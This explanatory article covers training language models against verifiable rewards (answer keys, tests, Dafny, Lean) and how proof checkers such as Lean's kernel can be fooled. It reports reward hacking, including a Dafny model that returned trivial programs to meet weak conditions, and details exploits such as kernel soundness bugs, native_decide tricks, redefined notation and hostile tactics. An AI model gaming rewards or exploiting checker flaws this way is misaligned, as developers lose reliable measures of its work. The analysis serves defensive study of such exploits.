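Training by imitation raises the probability of text that somebody else wrote. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this limits a model to the quality of the examples, and that human-written solutions often leave out useful parts of the work, such as rechecking a step. With a verifiable reward, the model learns from its own attempts, and the developer needs only a way to recognise success. The model can earn the reward with a method that appears in nobody's worked solution.

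Training on the reward only changes the probability of answers the model has written, so the model has to produce a method at least occasionally before the reward can reinforce it. DeepSeek's base model had already been trained on a great deal of maths and code. Some of the web pages in that training data also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the model may not have discovered its reasoning habits entirely on its own.

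In *ExecVerify*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training on predicting what happens when a program runs, a task where a machine can check every step. Earlier methods trained models to copy a stronger model's explanations without checking the variable values they mentioned. Tang and colleagues ran each program and rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correctly predicting the next line to run, the variables' values and types, and the final output. The model's average score on three sets of code-reasoning tests rose from 60.8 to 80.8, slightly above the 77.9 of a 32-billion-parameter model.

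A warm-up on a stronger model's explanations still helped. When the reward covered only a program's inputs and outputs, the warm-up raised the average from 71.4 to 76.3. Without it, the same reward raised accuracy in one of the test sets from 60.3% to 77.3% on final outputs and from 51.7% to 65.1% on variable values. Accuracy on the order in which the lines run barely changed, from 49.7% to 50.4%, and reached 73.0% only when the reward also covered the program's steps.

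Human ratings can also reward an answer that nobody wrote in advance, but they are slow to collect, and training can involve millions of answers. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. DeepSeek decided against reward models for reasoning problems because it had seen models learn to exploit them. It did use them for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task it was meant to measure).

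### Matching an answer key

For maths problems, R1-Zero had to put its final answer in a specified format so that a program could compare it with the stored one. Giving the correct answer and placing its reasoning between markers earned equal rewards, and the model saw no worked solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem. As training went on, its answers grew longer, it began to reconsider its own steps, and its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

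These results were striking in January 2025, though the strongest models have since come close to full marks in such competitions. The reward ignored how R1-Zero's reasoning was written, and that reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance.

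Checking an answer against a key doesn't test how the model reached it. Suppose a coat costs $80 after a 20% discount, and the question asks for its original price. A model that treats the discount as $20 and adds it to $80 gets the correct answer, $100, and rewarding that answer in training makes the mistake more likely.

Answer keys can also be wrong, even when experts write them. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a program scores the answers. In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation behind it, announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12 (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). Faults affected 38% of the hardest 50 problems and 43% of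 the other 300.

Questions can contain errors, as can stored answers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrected FrontierMath set shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability, so the old set presumably marked some correct answers as wrong. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

FrontierMath is a test, but the same kind of error in a training set's answer key would change what a model learns. Suppose the key for the coat problem said 96. The five answers that multiplied by 1.2 would earn the reward and the three correct ones wouldn't, so the model would learn to add 20% to the sale price. A key of 417 would do much less harm because the model would almost never give that answer, so all eight attempts would score 0 and the weights wouldn't change. Errors in a key do the most harm when they match a mistake the model already tends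 to make, and people who write keys may well make the same mistakes.

### Passing tests

Most programming problems have many correct solutions, so developers reward models for writing programs that pass tests. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models on programming-contest problems. A model wrote a program, the software ran it on a few public tests, and if any failed, the model saw the results and tried again, up to three attempts in all. The reward was +1 if the final program passed every public test and a larger set of private tests, and −1 if it failed any. Each attempt without valid code lowered the reward by 0.2.

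The private tests were there because the feedback shows the expected outputs of the public tests, which a model could copy into its next program. The table shows how often the 70-billion-parameter version solved new contest problems, using three programs in each case.

| How the model used its three programs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate attempts | 26.2% | 30.3% |
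| Up to three attempts, with test results in between | 27.4% | 40.1% |

Seeing the test results raised the model's score by about one point before training and by almost ten afterwards. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the real results with those of a faulty program for an unrelated problem, the model became much worse at repairing its code. The training had therefore taught it to use the feedback as well as to write better first attempts.

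The gain carried over to HumanEval+, the benchmark whose extra tests exposed so many faulty programs, where the score rose from 75.0% to 80.4%. On contest problems, the gain was smaller when the model could write 100 programs per problem and choose ten, with the score rising from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues think the training made the model's programs less varied. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter version became slightly worse at contest problems when it made separate attempts.

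In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) argue for a learned reward on larger software tasks, because tests give only a pass or a fail, and tests taken from real projects can be too specific or unrelated to the reported problem. They trained a model to read the record of an attempt and estimate the probability that it solved the task. A coding model rewarded with these estimates scored 3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than one rewarded with test results. This is modest support for learned rewards, since SWE-bench Verified also has faulty tests. The reward model was itself trained on attempts labelled by running tests, so it didn't entirely escape the tests' mistakes.

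Shum and colleagues also compared two early reward models that were almost equally good at picking the best of many attempts. Training went smoothly with one but became unstable and collapsed with the other, which often gave high scores to failed attempts.

### Passing a proof checker

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained against Lean. It builds a proof from tactics, short commands that each move the proof forward a step. Its reward is −1 for every tactic, so it learns to look for short proofs, and a proof counts only if Lean verifies it.

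Few problems were available in Lean's language, so the team had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into around 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof was randomly told to either prove or disprove each one. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving the resulting statement. The main phase of training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips).

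AlphaProof solved 33.2% of past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad when given two minutes on one TPU per problem. It solved 58.3% when given about 500 TPU-days per problem, most of which went to further training on variations of that problem. At the 2024 Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, each after two to three days of this training. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

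At the Olympiad, experts translated the problems into formal statements by hand, because a proof of the wrong statement would have earned no points. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For these, another model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones before trying to prove the right one.

Later systems trained in similar ways have improved further. According to Tan, Seed-Prover 1.5 solves nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a set of university-level competition problems written in Lean.

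### A model that learned to return zero

Tan tried the same approach on programs in Dafny, a language in which a solver tries to prove that code meets its stated conditions. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 618 tasks, with another 265 kept out of training for validation. Given a description of each task and its formal conditions, the model had to write the missing code. The reward was 1 if Dafny proved the program correct, 0.1 if the program built but Dafny couldn't prove it, and 0 otherwise. A program also scored 0 if it changed the conditions or used a command that switches off the proof.

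| Stage of training | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 0.022 |
| Best validation result (step 430) | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| End (step 500) | 0.752 | 0.539 |

Towards the end, the model was still improving on its training tasks while getting worse on the others, which suggests overfitting. Tan then read the model's programs for five validation tasks, which the software had logged throughout training, and found a bigger problem. Many of the programs were only a line or two long. One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be zero or more, so the model returned 0, and Dafny correctly proved that 0 met the condition. Another asked for the area of a farm, and its conditions included a helper function that computed the area, so the model called that function.

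Tan calls this specification hacking, and also suspects that the model exploited the 0.1 reward for programs that build, because its outputs settled into templates that built whether or not they could be proved. But that partial credit can't explain much of the rise. Even if every unproved program had earned it, about 49% of the validation programs must have been proved for the reward to average 0.539. At most 0.05 of that average came from programs that only built, so the weak conditions are the more serious worry. Five tasks are too few to show how many of the proved programs were trivial.

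Elsewhere in the thesis, Tan defines a "hack rate" as the share of proved programs that altered the conditions or used a forbidden command. The program that returned 0 did neither, so it would count as a success and not as a hack.

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tasks in the wider benchmark for difficulty, how faithfully the conditions matched the description and how much they gave away. This filter kept just under half of the 2,334 tasks. The same kind of training on these tasks raised validation reward from 0.003 to 0.247, but it fell to 0.097 by the end. Removing the easy rewards also left fewer tasks on which some of the model's attempts passed and others failed.

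Another experiment gave a 30-billion-parameter model four attempts per task and showed it Dafny's error messages. It solved 5.4% of the validation tasks before training and 31.1% afterwards. Tan compares the 31.1% with the 9.7% from the previous experiment, but the rise from 5.4% is the fairer measure. The 9.7% is an average reward that includes credit for code that builds, and it came from a smaller model with one attempt per task.

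The error messages helped little. In 320 logged validation runs, 87 programs passed on the first attempt and only three passed after a failure, whereas the Llama model had learned to repair its programs. In the training logs, about half of the runs that began with a failure ended in empty or nearly empty programs, possibly because an empty program that builds still earns 0.1, while an ambitious repair that doesn't build earns nothing.

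### Why training finds the flaws

A real solution and a shortcut that passes the check earn the same reward, so the formula makes both more likely. It also favours whichever the model already produces more often. If 1% of attempts solve a task properly and 2% use a shortcut, the shortcut is reinforced twice as often and its lead grows. Shortcuts are often easier to write than solutions, as the cowbell program shows, and a shortcut that works on many tasks earns rewards on all of them.

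Training therefore undermines the estimate of how often a passing program is right. In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, 300 were right and 140 of the 700 wrong ones passed, so a passing program was right 68% of the time. Suppose training taught the model nothing except how to write wrong programs that pass, until 560 of the 700 did. The pass rate would rise from 44% to 86%, which would look like rapid progress to a developer watching the reward. But the number of correct programs would still be 300, and a passing program would be right only 35% of the time.

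Some researchers describe machine checks as if they were immune to this. Tan's own introduction calls proof checkers an "ideal reward signal for correctness" because their verdicts are automatic and always the same for the same input. The Dafny results support a narrower claim. Nothing in them suggests that Dafny accepted a false proof, and the programs did meet their stated conditions. What failed was the link between the conditions and the task. (Proof checkers can also have bugs of their own, though these are rare.)

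Tests are easier to fool. In the audit described in the last section, a model that was trying to cheat passed the repaired tests on 23 of 100 tasks, though that doesn't show how often models cheat in ordinary training.

According to DeepSeek, learned reward models seem even easier to exploit over a long training run, because the model being trained can find answers that the reward model overrates. On current evidence, a proof checker with carefully written conditions is the hardest to exploit, but few tasks have such conditions. DeepSeek says reliable rewards of this kind are difficult to build for tasks such as writing.

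### Does the gain reach questions with no check?

The gains clearly extend to new problems of the kind used in training, and to some related ones. Tang and colleagues found that training their model to predict what programs do also helped it write them. After further training on unit tests, the model averaged 57.1 on code-writing benchmarks, compared with 53.9 when it had the same further training without the prediction practice. These results don't show whether the training makes a model more truthful about history or medicine, because the reward never covered those subjects.

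DeepSeek's scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, give some indication. R1-Zero, which learned only from automatic rewards, answered 30.3% correctly. DeepSeek built the final R1 in stages, and the table gives the score after each stage.

| Stage of R1's training | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating a few thousand examples | 17.8% | 58.8% | 59.0% |
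| After reinforcement learning focused on reasoning | 28.2% | 64.2% | 74.0% |
| After more imitation, including general tasks | 24.9% | 66.9% | 78.1% |
| After a final round with automatic and learned rewards | 30.1% | 63.7% | 79.8% |

In the second row, the score on factual questions rose by more than 10 points after training on reasoning. Maths problems can't have taught the model many new facts, so the training more likely restored its ability to use what it already knew, which the imitation stage had disturbed. The final score of 30.1% is no better than R1-Zero's. The last round lowered the score on the Chinese questions, but it mixed several kinds of reward, so the effect of the automatic ones is unclear.

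These percentages count only correct answers. They don't show whether the model made up answers to the other questions or admitted that it didn't know, and readers who can't check its answers need to know which it tends to do.

The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so it favors guessing over "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Whenever another answer in the group is right, the formula makes "I don't know" less likely, just as it does a wrong answer. FrontierMath scores models the same way, giving no points for a wrong or missing answer.

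Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses c points, a right one earns 1 and declining to answer earns 0. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × c, which is positive only if p is above c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when p is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3, when p is above 75%. The −1 in the reward for the Llama models doesn't have this effect, because those models had no option to decline.

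A model trained on machine verdicts can learn to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, at least on tasks like those it was trained on. The reward model for software tasks did this, though its accuracy depended heavily on its training data. Shum and colleagues found that the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual share of successes was 0.481 with 500 training examples, about seven times as large as with 100,000. The model judged other models' code, so this doesn't show that a chatbot would become better at judging its own claims about the world.

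OpenAI's attempt to train GPT-5 to admit failure, described earlier, suggests that this kind of honesty carries over only partly to other kinds of tasks. The model improved much less on other researchers' unanswerable questions than on tasks like those used in training.

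## How does Lean check a proof, and how can the check go wrong?

Lean turns every proof into an explicit object called a proof term, which its kernel checks against the stated theorem. Training rewards whatever a checker accepts, so it matters whether a checker can accept something false. In July 2026, Lean's kernel and a second kernel that people use as a cross-check both accepted an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of a famous open conjecture.

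### From a statement to a proof term

Every expression in Lean has a type. The type of 3 is `Nat`, the natural numbers. A statement is also a type, and its values are its proofs, so proving a statement means constructing a value of that type. Lean checks a proof much as it checks that a program passes a number where it needs a number.

Here is about the smallest useful theorem there is. If p and q both hold, then q and p both hold.

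```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The part before `:=` is the formal statement, where `Prop` is the type of statements, `∧` means "and", and `h` names the assumption that p and q both hold. The lines after `by` are tactics. The first splits the goal `q ∧ p` into two goals, q and p. The other two prove those goals using the right and left halves of `h`, respectively.

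Running the tactics produces this proof term:

```lean
fun p q h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

It is a function. Given any p and q, and a proof `h` of `p ∧ q`, it returns a proof of `q ∧ p`. `And.intro` is the rule that packs a proof of one statement and a proof of another into a proof of both. The kernel works out the type of the term from the inside:

| Part of the term | Its type |
|---|---|
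| `h` | `p ∧ q` |
| `h.right` | `q` |
| `h.left` | `p` |
| `And.intro h.right h.left` | `q ∧ p` |
| The whole function | For all p and q, if `p ∧ q` then `q ∧ p` |

The last type matches the theorem's statement, so the kernel accepts the term. If a faulty tactic had put the halves in the wrong order, the type in the fourth row would be `p ∧ q`, which doesn't match the statement, and the kernel would reject the term.

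Some types match only after a calculation. Lean can prove 1241 × 123 = 152,643 with `rfl`, the rule that anything equals itself, but the kernel has to evaluate the left side to see that the two sides are the same. Lean defines a natural number as either zero or the successor of another natural number, and counting up to 152,643 in single steps would be slow, so the kernel has a faster routine for large whole numbers. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a checker, lists this routine as an optional extension. The routine saves a lot of time but adds code that has to be correct.

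### Why the author doesn't matter

A reader doesn't have to trust Lean's tactics, because they have to end with a term that the kernel accepts. This holds even if a tactic is thousands of lines long and full of bugs, or if a language model wrote it or guessed at tactics a million times until something worked. Under this design, which computer scientists call the de Bruijn criterion, the search for a proof can be as complicated as anyone likes, provided that it produces a term in a small language that a small program can check.

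The trusted base for a Lean proof (everything that must work correctly for the verdict to be reliable) consists of Lean's logic, the kernel and the computer that runs the kernel. Running a verified program after compiling it adds the compiler to that base. For example, if a programmer proves in Lean that a leap-year function is right for every year, the proof is about the function as Lean's logic defines it. The compiled version will behave the same way only if the compiler is correct.

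Software outside the kernel still has to translate the author's statement into the kernel's language. Several of the problems below arise in this step.

### What a successful build leaves open

When Lean accepts a theorem, the editor shows two blue check marks beside it. According to Lean's manual, these are enough for everyday work with honest authors. The manual also describes a series of stricter checks, because a file can build without errors and still not prove its theorem.

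The most common gap is `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Mathematicians often use it to outline an argument before filling in the steps. Lean warns about a `sorry` in a theorem's own proof, but a theorem that relies on an earlier one whose proof is `sorry` still gets blue check marks.

An author can also add an axiom. For example, a file could declare Goldbach's conjecture as an axiom called `goldbach`, then use it to prove that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Subtracting 3 from such a number leaves an even number above 2, which is the sum of two primes by `goldbach`. Lean will rightly accept this proof, since the conclusion follows from the unproved conjecture.

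The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem uses, directly or through earlier theorems. For `swap` it reports none. Most serious mathematics uses some or all of Lean's three standard ones:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a new type groups several things together, members of the same group become equal. On a clock face, 1 and 13 are the same hour.
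- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one value, Lean may pick one, without a rule for finding it.

| What the listing contains | What it means |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the three standard axioms | The proof rests on Lean's own logic |
| `sorryAx` | There is a gap in this proof or in one it uses |
| A name containing `native_decide`, or `Lean.trustCompiler` in older versions | The proof takes the result of compiled code on trust |
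| Any other name, such as `goldbach` | The author, or the author of an imported library, assumed something extra |

The third row concerns long computations, such as testing Goldbach's conjecture on many numbers. The kernel calculates slowly, so an author can have Lean run compiled code instead and take the result as an axiom. The proof then depends on the whole compiler and on every place where somebody has replaced a function's definition with faster code that is supposed to do the same thing. Since version 4.29, Lean has created a separate axiom for each such computation.

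In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits reported in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that a low-level function for cutting up strings returned one result by its logical definition and another from its faster compiled code if the requested position was extremely large. This gives a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. (From 0 = 1, for example, multiplying both sides by any number n gives 0 = n, so all numbers are equal.) The company used it to write a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that was a few lines long and got blue check marks. It had found the fault while trying out a code-review tool with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

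The bug was not in the kernel, and `#print axioms` exposes the trick by listing a fourth axiom with `native_decide` in its name. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report, and a fix for the remaining mismatch, credited to a volunteer, followed five days later. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 have the fault.

### Notation, and files that run code

Listing the axioms doesn't help if the statement doesn't mean what it appears to mean. Lean lets authors define their own notation, so a file could redefine the plus sign to add one more than usual. "2 + 2 = 5" would then have a valid proof that uses no suspicious axioms. The kernel receives only the expression that Lean's front end made from the plus sign. Subtler versions change a definition several layers down, where a referee is unlikely to look, or use a letter from another alphabet that looks identical on screen.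 *Type Checking in Lean 4* calls protection against such tricks "somewhat of an open issue". Some external checkers can print the statement without the author's notation, which helps a careful reader.

Tactics are programs that run while Lean builds the file, and they can do anything that a program on that computer can do. A hostile tactic could add an unchecked theorem to Lean's memory or tamper with the computer itself, which would make any check on that computer unreliable after that. The tool lean4checker catches the simpler attacks by reading the stored proofs from disk and running them through the kernel again. It doesn't validate the format of the stored files, so a determined attacker could corrupt them.

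The Lean manual distinguishes "honest" proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones, which are meant to mislead, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. This distinction isn't much use for a model trained to get proofs accepted. The manual recommends its strictest check for proofs from "unaligned AI", prize competitions and proof marketplaces.

### The kernel bugs of July 2026

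All of this assumes that the kernel is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of something false. Carneiro (2024) writes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel during Lean 3's entire release history. The designers had kept the kernel small partly because of periodic reports of such bugs in Coq, an older proof assistant now called Rocq. Lean 4 was a rewrite of nearly everything except the kernel, which gained large-number arithmetic, nested inductive types and built-in projections for speed. These additions introduced some soundness bugs.

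An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its values, such as zero and successor for the natural numbers. It is nested if its definition uses it inside another type, as in a tree whose nodes each hold a list of trees. A projection takes one component out of a structure, as `h.right` takes the second half of `h`. Nested inductive types and projections both came up again in the summer of 2026.

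On 22 July, Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1 announced a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a hostile program make the kernel accept a proof of any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, where it could already have bypassed the check more directly.

The next one was worse, and concerned the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`, that proved the conjecture false. Both Lean and nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it.

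skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes at length from the account that Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, gave afterwards. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan boiled the file down to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported it. The "disproof" therefore contained no information about the Collatz conjecture, since the same trick would have proved the conjecture true. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour and released version 4.32.2 the same day.

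De Moura traces the result to two unrelated bugs. When Lean's kernel processed a nested type, it rewrote the definition in a simpler form. This could drop a parameter that the definition never used, and the kernel then never checked what the author had supplied for it. Nanoda, the second kernel, did check this, but it failed to check the type name in a projection. The Collatz file passed both kernels because what it supplied for such a parameter contained a projection with the wrong type name.

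Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed about a week before the Lean report, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the file. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that both bugs surfaced in the same weeks because models had just become strong enough to find them.

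Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0, published on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel. The last column is about Comparator, which Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources.

| Kind of change in version 4.33.0 | Number | Could it get a false proof past Comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness bug | 2 | Yes, unless another kernel such as nanoda also checked the proof |
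| Soundness bug | 3 | No |
| Possible soundness bug | 1 | No |
| Extra checks and changes with no known effect on soundness | 6 | Not applicable |

The two bugs in the first row are the Collatz bug and one involving how the kernel recognises that a type is a statement.

The Collatz bug probably did very little damage to the proofs that people had already checked. An ordinary definition can't trigger it, because Lean's front end catches the bad argument before it reaches the kernel. An author has to use code to send the definition directly to the kernel. Mathlib, with more than 270,000 theorems, also passes the corrected kernel, so its theorems didn't depend on the missing check. Anyone unsure about an older proof can run it through a current version of Lean.

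The bugs are more serious in training. The Dafny model in the last section found and exploited weak conditions one task at a time, but a kernel bug that proves a contradiction works on every task. A model that found one would earn full reward wherever it used it. None of these accounts describes this happening during training, but the Collatz file shows that a person working with a 2026 model could produce such a proof, and the automatic check would have accepted it.

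Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote about the episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog, Machine Logic. He said he was not gloating, because Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too, and a monstrous new one might turn up tomorrow. Carneiro's paper partly answers the question in Paulson's title. Lean's developers extended the kernel for performance, and the two bugs that let the Collatz file through were in two of the three features that Carneiro had listed in 2024.

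### Checking a proof from a stranger

Comparator is meant for the situation in which the person supplying the proof can't be trusted. Lean's developers built it to support the AIMO competitions, where models compete to solve maths problems. According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, it works like this:

1. The person who wants the proof writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The other party supplies a solution file, which contains the same theorem with a proof.
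2. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox, a restricted environment that stops the file's own code from altering the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the results as plain data in the kernel's language.
4. It compares everything that the theorem's statement uses, down through the definitions, and requires the two files to agree.
5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally the standard three.
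6. It runs the exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user has switched this on, through nanoda.

The export in step 3 matters most. A Lean file is a program, but the exported file is a long list of definitions and terms that another program reads, and it can't run anything. After the export, bugs in tactics, the editor or Lean's handling of its own memory no longer matter. The remaining worry is that the data might exploit a bug in the kernel, as the Collatz proof could.

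The redefined plus sign fails at step 4, because the solution's statement would use a different definition from the challenge's. The "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem fails at step 5 because it uses an extra axiom. Step 5 also makes Comparator reject honest proofs that rely on compiled code. Outside kernels couldn't check those proofs anyway, since they don't have Lean's compiler.

Comparator still relies on some assumptions. The sandbox must be secure, and the documentation includes a workaround for a known weakness in the current one. The solution file must not have been built beforehand, because its code could change the challenge unnoticed. The challenge must also state the right theorem, which Comparator cannot check.

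A related weakness arises when the challenge leaves a blank for the answer. Suppose the challenge is to decide whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true by filling in an equivalent statement, which is expected to be "true" or "false". A solution could fill in the Riemann Hypothesis itself and prove in one step that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation requires a person or another program to check every filled-in blank.

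### How much does a second kernel add?

In slides from June 2026, Lean's developers (2026) argued that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither kernel would catch alone. The comparison misses a bug when the kernels agree on a wrong result, as two kernels did seven weeks later when they both accepted a false proof.

A second kernel greatly reduces the risk from accidental errors. If two kernels each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly accepting a given faulty proof, and their errors were independent, both would accept it 1 time in 100 million. But the Collatz file wasn't an accident of that sort. A person or model searching for a false proof can try many candidates and keep one that passes both kernels, so multiplying the two probabilities no longer gives the risk. The risk depends instead on whether a single proof can trigger a bug in each kernel, and whether the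 search finds that proof.

Bugs in different kernels aren't independent, partly because some kernels share code. Carneiro wrote Lean4lean, the checker in his paper, in Lean and derived it from the official kernel. It also had the Collatz bug, because its handling of inductive types is ported from that kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that Lean4lean isn't really an independent implementation.

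Separately written kernels can also make the same mistakes. The Lean Kernel Arena website tests checkers on a common set of proofs, and in late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers, written in languages including Rust, C++, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. The tests include 97 invalid proofs. Fifteen checkers, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, rejected all 97, while nine accepted at least one.

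Six of those nine accepted the same invalid proof, one that involves a nested type. They are written in Rust, Fortran, C++, Lean and a language called Vow. Two pairs have similar names and may share code, so it is fairer to count four: nanoclo, vow-lean-kernel, lazylean and metalean-slow, which made 2, 2, 3 and 4 such mistakes in total. If each checker's mistakes fell at random among the 97 tests, the chance that all four would coincide somewhere is about

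97 × (2/97) × (2/97) × (3/97) × (4/97) ≈ 1 in 19,000.

A more likely explanation is that nested types are hard for everybody to implement correctly. Another checker, metalean-fast, accepted five invalid proofs, all involving nested types.

Most of these checkers are experimental, and the leading ones do well on the same tests. But a perfect score doesn't rule out soundness bugs. The tests now include one on a nested type with an unused parameter, which looks like the Collatz bug, and every established checker passes it. The official kernel would have failed that test in June, but presumably nobody had thought to write it. Carneiro says testing is generally weak against soundness bugs because they tend to occur where the developer never considered an error possible.

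Even so, a second kernel is worth running. The Collatz file needed two unfixed bugs at once, and a version of nanoda one week newer would have rejected it. The second bug in the August table's first row would also have needed to be combined with another. The extra check takes little time. In the Arena's measurements, checking all of Mathlib takes about 34 minutes of processor time with the official kernel, 16 with nanoda and about one with the fastest checker. It makes sense to choose kernels with different authors and little common code, to keep them all up to date, and to use more than two when a lot depends on the answer. Adding lean4lean to the official kernel gives less protection than adding nanoda, though it would still catch a mistake in the C++ code that the port didn't copy.

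Someone training a model can also rerun the accepted proofs later on newer kernels. A proof that an old version accepted and a new one rejects would reveal an attempt that exploited a bug, but training would already have rewarded that attempt.

### Proving the checker correct

The other way to gain confidence in a kernel is to prove that it is sound, which is the long-term aim of lean4lean. Because this checker is written in Lean, people can state and prove theorems about it in Lean. A soundness proof has to show that Lean's logic doesn't lead to contradictions and that the checker's code follows that logic.

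Carneiro proved on paper that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory remains consistent when extended with certain very large infinite sets. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Carneiro's proof covered Lean 3 and doesn't apply directly to Lean 4, which has added features. Carneiro later found an error in one of the proof's technical lemmas. Consistency can still be proved another way, but a theorem that the checker's correctness depends on (roughly, that an expression can't have two different types) is a conjecture again. According to *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), the summary of a January talk at POPL, a programming-languages conference, nobody had yet written a machine-checkable proof of soundness.

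The published version of *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports a proof that parts of the kernel's code are correct. The work has exposed one soundness bug, which Lean's developers fixed. The July bugs suggest that the handling of inductive types, whose proof the 2024 version of the paper left for future work, most needs attention.

A prover can be fully verified, at least for a simpler logic than Lean's. In the lecture *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification*, Myreen (2019) goes through the soundness proof for Milawa, a prover whose kernel is about 2,000 lines of Lisp. The proof runs from Milawa's rules of inference down through the Lisp system, about 7,000 machine instructions, to a mathematical model of the processor. Anyone relying on this proof still has to trust the processor model, the actual chip and whichever checker accepted the proof. Milawa's logic is much simpler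 than Lean's, and its kernel has nothing like Lean's nested types.

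## Does the formal statement say what the question asked?

The formal statement sometimes differs from the question, and no improvement to the kernel would expose the mismatch. If the mistake makes the statement false, nobody can prove it, and the failed attempts may eventually lead someone to the mistake. But a mistake that makes the statement too easy still allows a valid proof, and there may be no sign that anything went wrong.

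### A theorem with one word missing

According to the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a nonempty compact set takes a largest value somewhere in that set. (A compact set of real numbers is one that is bounded and includes its own edges, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive.) Here is a Lean version with one condition missing:

```lean
theorem extreme_value (K : Set ℝ) (hK : IsCompact K)
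    (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry
```

The statement concludes that some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. Lean accepts it as well-formed and warns only about the missing proof. But the statement is false because it doesn't require K to be nonempty. The empty set is compact, and every function is continuous on it because it contains no point where continuity could fail. But it also contains no x where f could reach a maximum. Adding the hypothesis `K.Nonempty` fixes the statement.

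No model can prove the faulty version, but a model could prove its negation in a few lines by taking K to be the empty set, and that proof would show a reader which word is missing. A failed search for a proof is much less informative, because searches also fail on theorems that are true but difficult. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) hand-corrected 20 benchmark problems whose Lean statements were provably faulty. Two proving models had solved none of the 20 before the corrections. Afterwards one solved three and the other solved two, so the models would have failed on most of them anyway.

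People leave out such conditions because they take them for granted. One problem in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean, was to prove that if you mark the midpoint of every pair among 997 points in the plane, you mark at least 1,991 different points. The Lean version didn't require the 997 points to be different, and if they are all in the same place, there is only one midpoint.

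### Statements that become too easy

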